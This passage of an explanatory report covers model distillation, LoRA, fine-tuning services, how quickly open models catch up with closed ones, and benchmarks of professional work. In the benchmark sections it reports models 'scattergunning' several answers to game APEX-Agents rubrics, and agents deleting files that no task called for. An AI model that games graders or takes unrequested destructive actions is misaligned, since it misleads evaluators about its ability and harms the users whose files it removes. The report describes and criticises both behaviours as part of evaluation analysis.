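Resale is spreading the cost of tasks across more buyers. ChinaTalk estimates that American vendors sell about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese laboratories, some of which reportedly buy the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic do. Once a vendor has built an environment, selling it again costs almost nothing. Vendors also have a reason to sell quickly, because an environment loses value as models improve. A developer that wants its model to make better slides may eventually find it cheaper to have a model such as GPT-6 Astra write the examples, or even build the environment.

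## How is skill passed from one model to another?

Developers pass skill between models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. Distillation usually takes much less computation than the RL that gave the teacher its skill, because the student doesn't have to find a good method by trial and error. Several laboratories now use it to combine specialist models into one. It may also help open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, keep up with closed ones.

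### Learning from written solutions

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes out solutions and the student learns to imitate them through SFT. In 2025 DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher for smaller open models. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the start-up Thinking Machines, reports that two of these, Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 prompts with R1's answers. R1 itself scored 79.8%.

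Another 2025 project, s1, trained its student on only 1,000 worked solutions. These can hardly have taught it much mathematics, so they presumably brought out ability it already had. Improving further takes far more data. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 400,000 prompts and reached 60% on AIME 2024. Extrapolating from the trend, it estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

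Imitation works less well for longer answers because the student practises only on text the teacher wrote, and a good teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes. If the student taxes the designer's whole income in its second line, it has to continue from a situation its examples never covered, and one error can lead to more. Thinking Machines also cites research showing that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy, which would be a serious fault in medicine or law.

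### Letting the teacher score the student's work

On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by training the student on its own attempts at a task, as in RL. The teacher calculates how likely it would have been to produce each token in an attempt, given the tokens before it. Training then raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student did, and lowers it for the others.

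The quantity that training reduces is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = sum over tokens v of S(v) × log [S(v) / T(v)]

S(v) is the student's probability for token v, and T(v) is the teacher's. The reverse KL divergence is the average amount by which the student's log probability exceeds the teacher's, weighted by the student's probability for each token. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. It is called "reverse" because the forward version uses the teacher's probabilities as weights.

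Suppose the student has written "The tax is 20% of" and has to choose the next token. The probabilities are invented, and the example treats each number as one token.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage if written, log(T/S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| 45,000 | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| Another token | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

The reverse KL here is 0.6 × 2.48 − 0.3 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 0.69, or 1.23. If the student writes "60,000", that token gets an advantage of −2.48, while the sensible words before it get little or no penalty. GRPO would have given every token in the failed attempt the same negative advantage.

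Thinking Machines gives a real example in which a student model was asked about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" because the student can score well only by writing what the teacher would probably write. That protects against tricks that win undeserved marks from a rubric judge, but not against the teacher's own errors. If the teacher also applies the tax to income, the student will learn to calculate 12,000.

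### How much cheaper is it than reinforcement learning?

Alibaba's Qwen team made the most direct comparison, and Thinking Machines reproduces its figures. Both methods started from a similar student model that had already been trained on written solutions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
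| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1, the RL would have cost about $36,000 and the distillation $3,600.

Thinking Machines also reports savings, but it sells a training service on which customers can run this method. It raised its student from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 in about 150 steps. By its estimate, this took a ninth of the computation of SFT on 2 million prompts, or a thirtieth if the SFT total includes the computation the teacher uses to write the solutions. The comparison with RL depends on the extrapolated trend and on the company's assumption that RL would take about as much computation as the SFT.

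In a second experiment, Thinking Machines trained a base model with RL, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the same base. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps, while RL had taken about 70. Each step also took less computation, because distillation worked with fewer, shorter attempts. In all, distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation than RL, a much larger figure than in the first experiment.

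These savings exclude the cost of training the teacher. If an RL run costs $100,000 and distillation is 50 times cheaper, the first student brings the total to $102,000. The developer saves money only by reusing the skill. Ten students would bring the total to $120,000, compared with $1.1 million for eleven separate RL runs. Thinking Machines similarly describes RL as mostly a search for good strategies, and distillation as a shortcut to the strategy found by that search.

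A teacher model with higher test scores isn't always more useful to the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the two models need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training. In one of its experiments, teachers from the same family with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters were indistinguishable from the student's perspective. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a set of notes on a paper about the failures of on-policy distillation, reports that scoring only the tokens the student wrote is brittle over long attempts.

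### Adding private knowledge without losing other skills

On-policy distillation can also restore general abilities damaged by specialised training, a problem Baichuan had with its medical models. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then tested the model on their contents and on following instructions.

| Model | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
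| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

In the last stage, the original model acted as the teacher, using ordinary chat prompts unrelated to the documents. The student regained most of its lost ability to follow instructions and kept its new knowledge. A hospital could in principle train a model on its own guidelines in the same way, although one test on one company's documents is weak evidence that this would work in medicine.

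### Merging specialists into one model

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) uses a different teacher for each field. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi trained specialists from a shared SFT model, then used that same SFT model as the student. The student answered prompts from every field, and the specialist for each prompt's field scored the tokens in the answer.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* adds an ordinary RL advantage to the teacher's score:

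A = log(T/S) + α × A_outcome

Here A_outcome depends on whether the attempt succeeded, and α sets its weight. The second term encourages the student to outperform its teacher. Starting the specialists from the same model probably helps too, since they are then likely to reason in compatible ways.

This arrangement lets teams work at the same time. Suppose four specialists each need three weeks of RL and the merge takes one. Training one model on the four fields in turn would take 12 weeks. Separate teams would finish in four, though they would need more GPUs at once and the merge would add to the total computation. If a field has no good specialist, the student's starting version can serve as the teacher.

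*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* compares the merged model with the best teacher on 12 tests. The table shows the seven tests where the best teacher was a separate specialist.

| Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after | Difference from specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
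| LiveCodeBench (code) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom (tool use) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

The merged model scored almost as well as the specialists in mathematics, code and most tool use. The clear exception was search, where the specialist led the original student by 9.2 points and the merged model kept less than a third of that lead. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every field is therefore too strong. On the other five tests, no specialist had beaten the original student. Merging raised the score for hard chat prompts by 4.1 points and lowered the score for creative writing by 3.9. None of the 12 tests is devoted to medicine, law or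 finance, though the broad exams among them include some questions from these fields.

For V4, DeepSeek minimises a weighted sum of the student's reverse KL divergences from its teachers. It compares the models' probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of over 100,000. Scoring only the token that the student wrote takes less computation, but DeepSeek found that this estimate was noisy and often made training unstable. Storing that many probabilities for every position would take too much space, so *DeepSeek-V4* describes saving each teacher's last internal state and recomputing the probabilities during training.

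The method has also reached specialised work. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes an engineering model that merges four specialists. It uses the forward KL, which penalises the student for assigning low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. To save computation, it tracks the teacher's 32 most probable tokens individually and groups the rest together. Lambert says that the latest GPT models use MOPD too.

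Developers could instead average the specialists' weights, which needs no training, but averaging two good models often produces a bad one. VESSL AI, a vendor, quotes a comparison from a paper on MOPD in which plain averaging scored 0.328, adding up each specialist's changes to the shared model scored 0.857, and on-policy distillation scored 0.937.

Someone still has to decide which teacher should score the student's answer to each prompt. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies this choice and the handling of conflicts between fields as problems that every such system shares. For example, a question about medical negligence could go to a medical or a legal specialist model, and the two might favour quite different answers.

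### Training a small addition to a model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes it cheaper to customise a model by leaving its original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses

W′ = W + B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. The product B × A has the same dimensions as W, but it can change W in only 16 independent directions.

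The full model still has to process every token, so LoRA saves more memory than computation. The Decoder reports that LoRA also lets several customers' training runs share the same machines, because each customer needs only a separate adapter.

SiliconANGLE (2025) describes worse results than training all the weights as a common trade-off of LoRA, but reports that Thinking Machines had published a version that the company said could match full training. The study, *LoRA Without Regret*, argues that a pass-or-fail score provides about one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. R1-Zero's 5.3 million accuracy scores would therefore contain at most 5.3 million bits. At 16 bits per number, adapters for just three of the matrices above would take up 6.3 million bits, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. Storage space is not the same as capacity to learn, but the comparison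 shows why a small adapter may be enough for RL.

Written solutions contain much more information, and LoRA falls behind when a model learns from them. In Thinking Machines' mathematics experiment, a rank-32 adapter trailed full training by 13% after SFT on a large dataset and by 6% after on-policy distillation. In the experiment with company documents, the model trained with LoRA learned less of the new material and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions. LoRA is better for changing a model's behaviour than for teaching it large amounts of new knowledge, which limits its use for a law firm or hospital with many documents.

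### What can outside organisations do?

An organisation with its own data can pay to use most of these methods as a service, although one of the best-known services, OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, is closing. Customers supplied prompts and a grader, and OpenAI used RL to adapt one of its reasoning models. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* describes uses such as tax analysis, assigning medical codes and finding excerpts that support legal claims. It advises that the model must already succeed at the task occasionally, and that the task is too vague if two careful people often disagree about the answer.

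OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows how quickly access to fine-tuning narrowed. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and active customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. It also scheduled its fine-tuned o4-mini models to shut down on 23 October 2026. Three weeks before the May announcement, Microsoft (2026) had extended reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to more than 13 regions of its cloud service. Customers who adapt a closed model can lose that work when the owner retires the model.

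Thinking Machines' Tinker service trains open-weight models instead. Customers write a short program, and the service spreads the work over many GPUs. Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that it was bringing in revenue. Tinker also retires models, and by June 2026 it had dropped the two used in the mathematics experiment, but customers can run their open-weight models elsewhere.

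The hedge fund Bridgewater worked with Thinking Machines to build a model that picks out documents worth an investor's time. ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Financial Document Filtering with Expert Judgment* says they trained Qwen3-235B on labels from expert investors, partly with on-policy distillation. The model averaged 84.7% on six tasks. The best general model they tested, GPT 5.5, scored 78.2%, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*, so Bridgewater's model made 30% fewer errors.

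PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT* adds that each task cost 13.8 times less to run than with the frontier models. It also warns that nobody has independently verified the results and that both companies gain from them. The saving applies only to running the model and leaves out training and the experts' time. If, to use invented figures, training and the experts' time cost $500,000 and a general model costs five cents per document, the custom model would save about 4.6 cents per document. It would pay for itself after about 10.8 million documents, which a large fund might well read but a small practice would not.

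GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT within months, and a better general model could overtake Bridgewater's model too. Bridgewater's lead has a better chance of lasting, because the right answers depend on how its own investors work and aren't in public text.

### Does distillation explain how quickly open models catch up?

Open-weight models are taking less time to match leading closed models after the closed models are released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured this lag in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, using a different set of benchmarks for each period. An updated R1 took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the more recent period, when models were built to work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six months.

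The delay before open models catch up with closed ones has been described as halving with each period, but a fall from 8.5 months to six is only 29%. By the time an open model catches up, the developers of closed models have usually released something better. Benchmarks can also overstate how good open models are, because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public tests. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's measure, but SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for daily work.

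Cloutier and colleagues name distillation as one reason that advances don't stay secret, but they don't measure its effect. Lambert also discussed the question with Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, a September 2026 podcast. There is good reason to suspect that distillation matters, since copying a skill can take a small fraction of the computation needed to discover it, and the web text used to train DeepSeek-V3 already contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

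The cheapest methods are hard to use on a closed model. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and closed services generally return only their own answers. A competitor would usually have to train its model to imitate the closed model's written solutions, which takes more data and works less well on long tasks. This limit doesn't apply to the merging in MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek V4, where the teachers are the developers' own specialist models.

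Developers of open models also learn from one another. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from open models, including China's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its own open model. Developers adopt one another's published methods, such as GRPO, and some Chinese laboratories reportedly buy the same training environments as OpenAI and Anthropic. Distillation from closed models probably helps open models catch up sooner, but these other routes would too, so the measured catch-up times don't isolate its effect.

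## Have models improved at specialised work?

Models have improved quickly at specialised work on the tests that allow a fair comparison over time. How good they are depends on the kind of work. In 2026 the best models matched or beat a professional's work in about three-quarters of comparisons on one set of office tasks, but finished only about one in six freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. Some of the gains came from better tools and larger budgets, and the tests don't show how much came from training in a particular field.

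### First and latest scores

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of jobs. OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and produces a file, such as a spreadsheet or slides. Other experts compare the model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

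*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 projects, mostly ones that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The work took an average of 29 hours. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version as at least equal to the freelancer's, and the majority decides.

APEX-Agents is a benchmark from the data vendor Mercor. Bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers acted out 33 projects, producing an average of 166 files per project, and then wrote 480 tasks that depend on those files (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). A model grades each attempt against a rubric, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

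In medicine, OpenAI's HealthBench uses 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by models. A judge model grades responses against 48,562 criteria written by physicians. The table also includes a newer medical test and a legal one. A dash means no second score can fairly be compared with the first.

| Test | Tasks | How answers are scored | First score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, by professionals in 44 occupations | Experts compare them with a professional's work | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1, October 2025 | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
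| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects, mostly past freelance work | People judge whether a client would accept them | 2.5%, Manus, October 2025 | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 (better tools) |
| APEX-Agents | 480, by bankers, consultants and lawyers | A model checks every criterion | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026 | 49.6%, Gemini 3.5 Flash, by June 2026 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 240, revised from the above | The same, but hedged answers fail | 68.6%, Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | – |
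| HealthBench Hard | 1,000 difficult conversations, criteria by physicians | A model applies the criteria | Under 32%, best models, 2025 | – |
| HealthBench Professional | 525, by physicians | On the reply to a clinician | – | 64.5%, GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 |
| Harvey LAB (law) | 1,749, by attorneys | On finished documents | – | 27.4%, Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026 |

The February GDPval score comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which compares the three work benchmarks. The HealthBench Hard figure is from Warner and colleagues, and the November scores are from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

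The Remote Labor Index result rose from the equivalent of 6 projects to about 38, but the later models were also tested under more favourable conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and little relevant software. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. The spending limit had risen to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same round of tests, so the gap between it and Fable 5 is better evidence of a stronger model than the full rise from 2.5%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a slightly higher figure for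 Fable 5 in July, 16.1%.

At first, the projects that models completed were also worth less than average. Manus, an agent product, finished 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 that all the projects were worth.

APEX-Agents scores doubled in about five months, but some were inflated. In July 2026 Mercor noticed models giving several answers to questions that had only one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scattergunning". It raised scores because the rubrics checked only whether the right answer was present. A banker who sent a client two valuations, one based on the mean and one on the median, would not get credit for the correct one. Mercor removed the affected scores it knew about, but the 49.6% score predates the discovery, so scattergunning may have inflated it.

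Version 1.1 gives no credit for such answers. It also states the tasks more clearly, which raised scores overall, so the 68.6% can't be read as a 19-point gain over the earlier record. By November, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%. Mercor publishes both the share of tasks passed and the average share of criteria met, and doesn't say which this figure is.

Progress in medicine and law is harder to measure. The two HealthBench scores come from different questions, and the Harvey LAB result is a single measurement with a margin of error of 5.4 points either way. It shows that even the best model fails most of these legal tasks.

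### Why do the results differ so much?

Longer tasks aren't always harder for models. GDPval tasks take people several times as long as APEX-Agents tasks, yet the best scores in February 2026 were 74% on GDPval and 30% on APEX-Agents. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on tasks that take people longer. Models struggled to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours.

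How much information a model has to find for itself seems to matter more. GDPval's prompts and attached files contain everything relevant except facts that can be looked up on the web. In APEX-Agents, the instruction that settles a question may be in an old email, among files about unrelated work. Bennett and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's messages in 93.1% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%. On the same tasks, Kimi K3's pass rate was 29.7 points higher when it searched than when it didn't. Failures like these reflect poor working habits more than ignorance of law or finance, and training on other kinds of office work might fix them.

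The form of the task also affects scores. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 67.0% on Mercor's earlier test of 400 written cases in banking, consulting, law and medicine. On APEX-Agents, where it had to use files and software, GPT-5 met an average of 32.9% of the criteria and passed 18.3% of the tasks. The difference is similar in science. GPT-6 Astra answers 96.2% of the multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, but scores 36.0% on GeneBench-Pro, where it has to clean up and analyse messy genetic data. The GeneBench-Pro score is rough because the public set has only ten problems, but the difference is far too large for the small sample alone to explain.

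Performance also depends on the type of output. The Remote Labor Index requires videos, 3D models and music, which language models handle less well than text. In the first round, Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of the models' submissions were of poor quality and 35.7% had missing parts. One model delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Some scoring rules are much stricter than others. If passing a task requires meeting four criteria, a model that meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, will pass only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Similarly, on the 122 workflows in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% on average but passes only 45.9%. GDPval has no such requirement. A model only has to produce work that experts judge to be as good as one professional's attempt. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report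 on its own agent system, describes GDPval and APEX-Agents as complementary, with GDPval measuring the quality of the finished product and APEX-Agents measuring persistence under strict criteria.

A model can get different scores on nominally the same test. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% when Mercor ran APEX-Agents and 47.1% on a version run by the research firm Artificial Analysis. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use, warns that its APEX-Agents scores aren't comparable with Mercor's. It used each model's default reasoning effort, while Mercor's leaderboard uses the maximum.

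### Do the graders exaggerate progress?

A model used as a grader can make recent progress look larger than it is. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its average acceptance rate for older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. When the center used it on two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still put the models in roughly the right order, but its figures imply that success rates had risen more than fivefold from the older models' 3.3%, when they had roughly doubled according to human judges.

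For example, an architecture client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which current models do badly.

A judge can also be accurate and still reward bad answers. On 747 marks that experts had checked, the original APEX-Agents judge was right 98.5% of the time and wrongly passed only seven. It reliably confirmed when the right answer was present, but the rubrics had no criteria for penalising wrong answers given alongside it. Incomplete rubrics therefore cause the same problem in this test as they do in training.

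Human experts don't always agree either. Patwardhan and colleagues found that pairs of GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Agreement was much higher on the Remote Labor Index, at 94.4%, probably because most early submissions were obviously unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex.

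### Have models seen similar tasks before?

High scores may also reflect training on similar tasks. Mercor wrote new tasks in the style of several public tests and ran the same models on both.

| Test | Model | Public tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% |
| GDPval | Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% |
| GDPval | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% |
| MedXpertQA MM (medical images) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 71.2% |
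| HLE (academic questions) | Claude Opus 5 | 52.0% | 61.0% |

Models may have done better on the public GDPval tasks because they had trained on them or on close imitations. But the new tasks may also be harder, and the HLE result shows that Mercor's versions don't always match the originals in difficulty. Fable 5.1 lost 17.9 points on GDPval and Gemini 4 Argon lost 9.5. Harder tasks would probably have affected the two models more equally, so the difference suggests that training played a part, though with only 132 new tasks, some of it could be chance. Mercor also sells new tasks, so it benefits if people distrust old ones. The GDPval scores here are from Mercor's own runs and don't extend the official series in the first table.

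The same concern applies to Mercor's own tests. *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 tasks for sale from the network of experts that built APEX-Agents. A model trained on those tasks may improve more on the benchmark than it would in a real bank or law firm. Vidgen and colleagues also published all 480 original tasks with their rubrics and model answers. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private and uses human judges, so familiarity with the tasks is a less likely explanation for its rising scores.

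### Specialised training or a better general model?

Any of these score increases could come from training in the field, general improvement, or both. Gemini 3.5 Flash may have a better base model than Gemini 3 Flash, more general RL, more legal and financial tasks in its training, or all of these. Separating the causes requires an experiment that starts from one base model and changes only the training.

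In their rubric experiments, Gunjal and colleagues improved one small model's results on HealthBench by changing only how it was trained. In the main experiment, they also tried using the same generic criteria, such as whether the answer was concise, for every prompt. This worked less well than criteria written for each medical question, which suggests that the medical content mattered. However, they didn't compare these gains with what a newer base model would have achieved without medical training.

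Mercor has reported a larger gain on professional tasks, but this is only a company claim. In a post listed on Backlist's *@mercor_ai* (2026), it said that an algorithm from Trajectory Labs had raised the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 5% to 25% on APEX-Agents. The model started from the same weights, so the extra training must account for the gain. If that training used the benchmark's own tasks, the result is weak evidence of improvement on new work. Even if the claim is accurate, 25% only matches the score of the best general model in January 2026, and another general model had scored 49.6% by June. BloombergGPT similarly lost its early lead to general models.

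General models also lead most current rankings. The top five on HealthBench Professional are all general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although makers of specialised models may not have entered theirs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model of that name as the best for professional work. Mercor's September rankings partly support this, with Astra first in law and consulting but Claude Fable 5.1 first in banking. Bridgewater's specialised model for picking out documents is a reported exception to the general models' lead.

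Some improvement requires no training. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully, including by viewing them as images. GPT-5 had been leaving stray black squares in over half of its PDFs, and the prompt eliminated them. Experts' preference for its work rose by five percentage points. Better instructions and tools can therefore account for part of what looks like progress in a model, especially when testers improve them between rounds.

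### From test scores to time saved

A model can save an expert time even if its work is often unusable. Suppose the expert reviews a draft for r hours and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task in h hours. If the draft is good enough with probability p, the expected time is:

T = r + (1 − p) × h

If a GDPval task takes an expert seven hours and reviewing the model's output takes one, an expert who redoes the failures would spend an average of 4.7 hours per task at a success rate of 47.6%, and 2.8 hours at 74%. The expert breaks even when the success rate equals the review time divided by the task time (p = r/h), which here is 14%. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated savings for several similar arrangements, but they modelled how experts might work and did not observe anyone using the system in a job.

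The formula assumes that the expert always notices a bad draft. A lawyer who misses a faulty clause may lose far more than the hours saved. Review also takes longer when a model is inconsistent. In the first APEX-Agents results, Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 13.4% in all eight. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model on the revised version, passed 56.3% of tasks in all four attempts.

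A pass rate also doesn't measure damage outside the task. Agents deleted files in 36 of the original study's 30,720 attempts, although no task called for it. That is a low rate, but deleting one client file can matter more than many correct answers.

The tests leave out much of what professionals do. GDPval excludes work that depends on confidential personal data, in-house software or conversations with colleagues, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require teamwork or discussion with the client. In all three work benchmarks, the model gets one set of instructions and nobody answers its questions. Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores to change these jobs without fully automating them, because people would spend more of their time delegating work and checking the results. None of these benchmarks measures how much professionals benefit from using a model. To measure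 that, researchers would have to compare professionals working with and without a model in their ordinary jobs, and record both the time saved and the errors that reach clients or patients.

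## Is a training cycle becoming cheaper and shorter?

Matching an older model is getting cheaper, but training the best current model costs more each year, and so does the research around it. People often mix up these three costs when they say that training has become cheaper. Better software shortens the training cycle by reducing wasted time, but some of the tasks that models practise on now take more than an hour per attempt, which lengthens it.

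### Matching an older model

Most of the evidence here is about the cost of using a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates, "very roughly", that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. MIT FutureTech, a research group, gives the same range for the price of a given level of benchmark performance. At those rates, a job that costs $50,000 to run today would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in a year and $500 to $2,000 in two.

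One of Epoch AI's examples uses FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2, with its reasoning effort set to low, used about 5 million for the same score. Because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell less than the token count did. It fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

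Running costs fall because developers train small models to match larger ones, often by distillation, and train models to reason in fewer tokens. These savings offset some of the spending on training. New chips also lower running costs by doing more computation per dollar.

But the price of using a model can fall without training becoming cheaper, for example because the seller accepts a smaller margin. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so prices may have fallen less for real work. It also has doubts about its earlier price data, which didn't account for reasoning models. If demand for computing outruns supply, Epoch AI expects the most capable models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones.

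Direct estimates of training efficiency depend heavily on what researchers measure. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much accuracy as GRPO from each tenfold increase in computation, though on much smaller runs than those behind OpenAI's reasoning models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) compares designs for a base model by how much training each needs to reach the same result. Its chosen design alternates ordinary layers with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only a few of their parts for each token. This design needed about 6% less computation and 27% less time to reach the same result as one with experts in every layer.

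### Training the best model of the day

The largest laboratories have moved much of their computing from pretraining to post-training. In the SemiAnalysis estimate that Lambert reproduces, post-training and RL grow from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computation in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and neither company has published a breakdown in this form.

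The amount of computation used for pretraining may have grown even though its share fell, because the total has grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If the two companies' combined total grew 16-fold over the period that SemiAnalysis covers, about as much as OpenAI's did from 2023 to 2025, computation for post-training would have grown 176-fold (16 × 55/5) and computation for pretraining by about two-thirds (16 × 7/67 = 1.67).

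Developers have made this change at different speeds. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that the Qwen team used about 5% as much computation for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google had probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro by its launch. By their account, OpenAI went furthest, building o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. They suggested that OpenAI did this partly because it had problems with pretraining, so its example doesn't show that reusing a base model was the cheapest choice.

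A large RL run can now use more computing time than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Microsoft AI's largest RL job used 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If it ran for 30 days (an assumed length), it would have taken 3.5 million chip-hours, about 24 times as many as R1's post-training and nearly a third more than V3's pretraining. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the job would have cost $7 million. The real cost would be higher because the GB300 is newer and more expensive than the chips DeepSeek used.

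Microsoft AI also makes more attempts at each useful task than DeepSeek did, with 144 compared with 16 per question in R1-Zero's run. Its system first makes 16 attempts and checks how many succeed. It makes the other 128 only if the success rate is in a useful range. This check improves efficiency by avoiding 89% of the attempts on tasks that are too easy or too hard.

### Paying for the research programme

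The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of a laboratory's spending on computing for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public.

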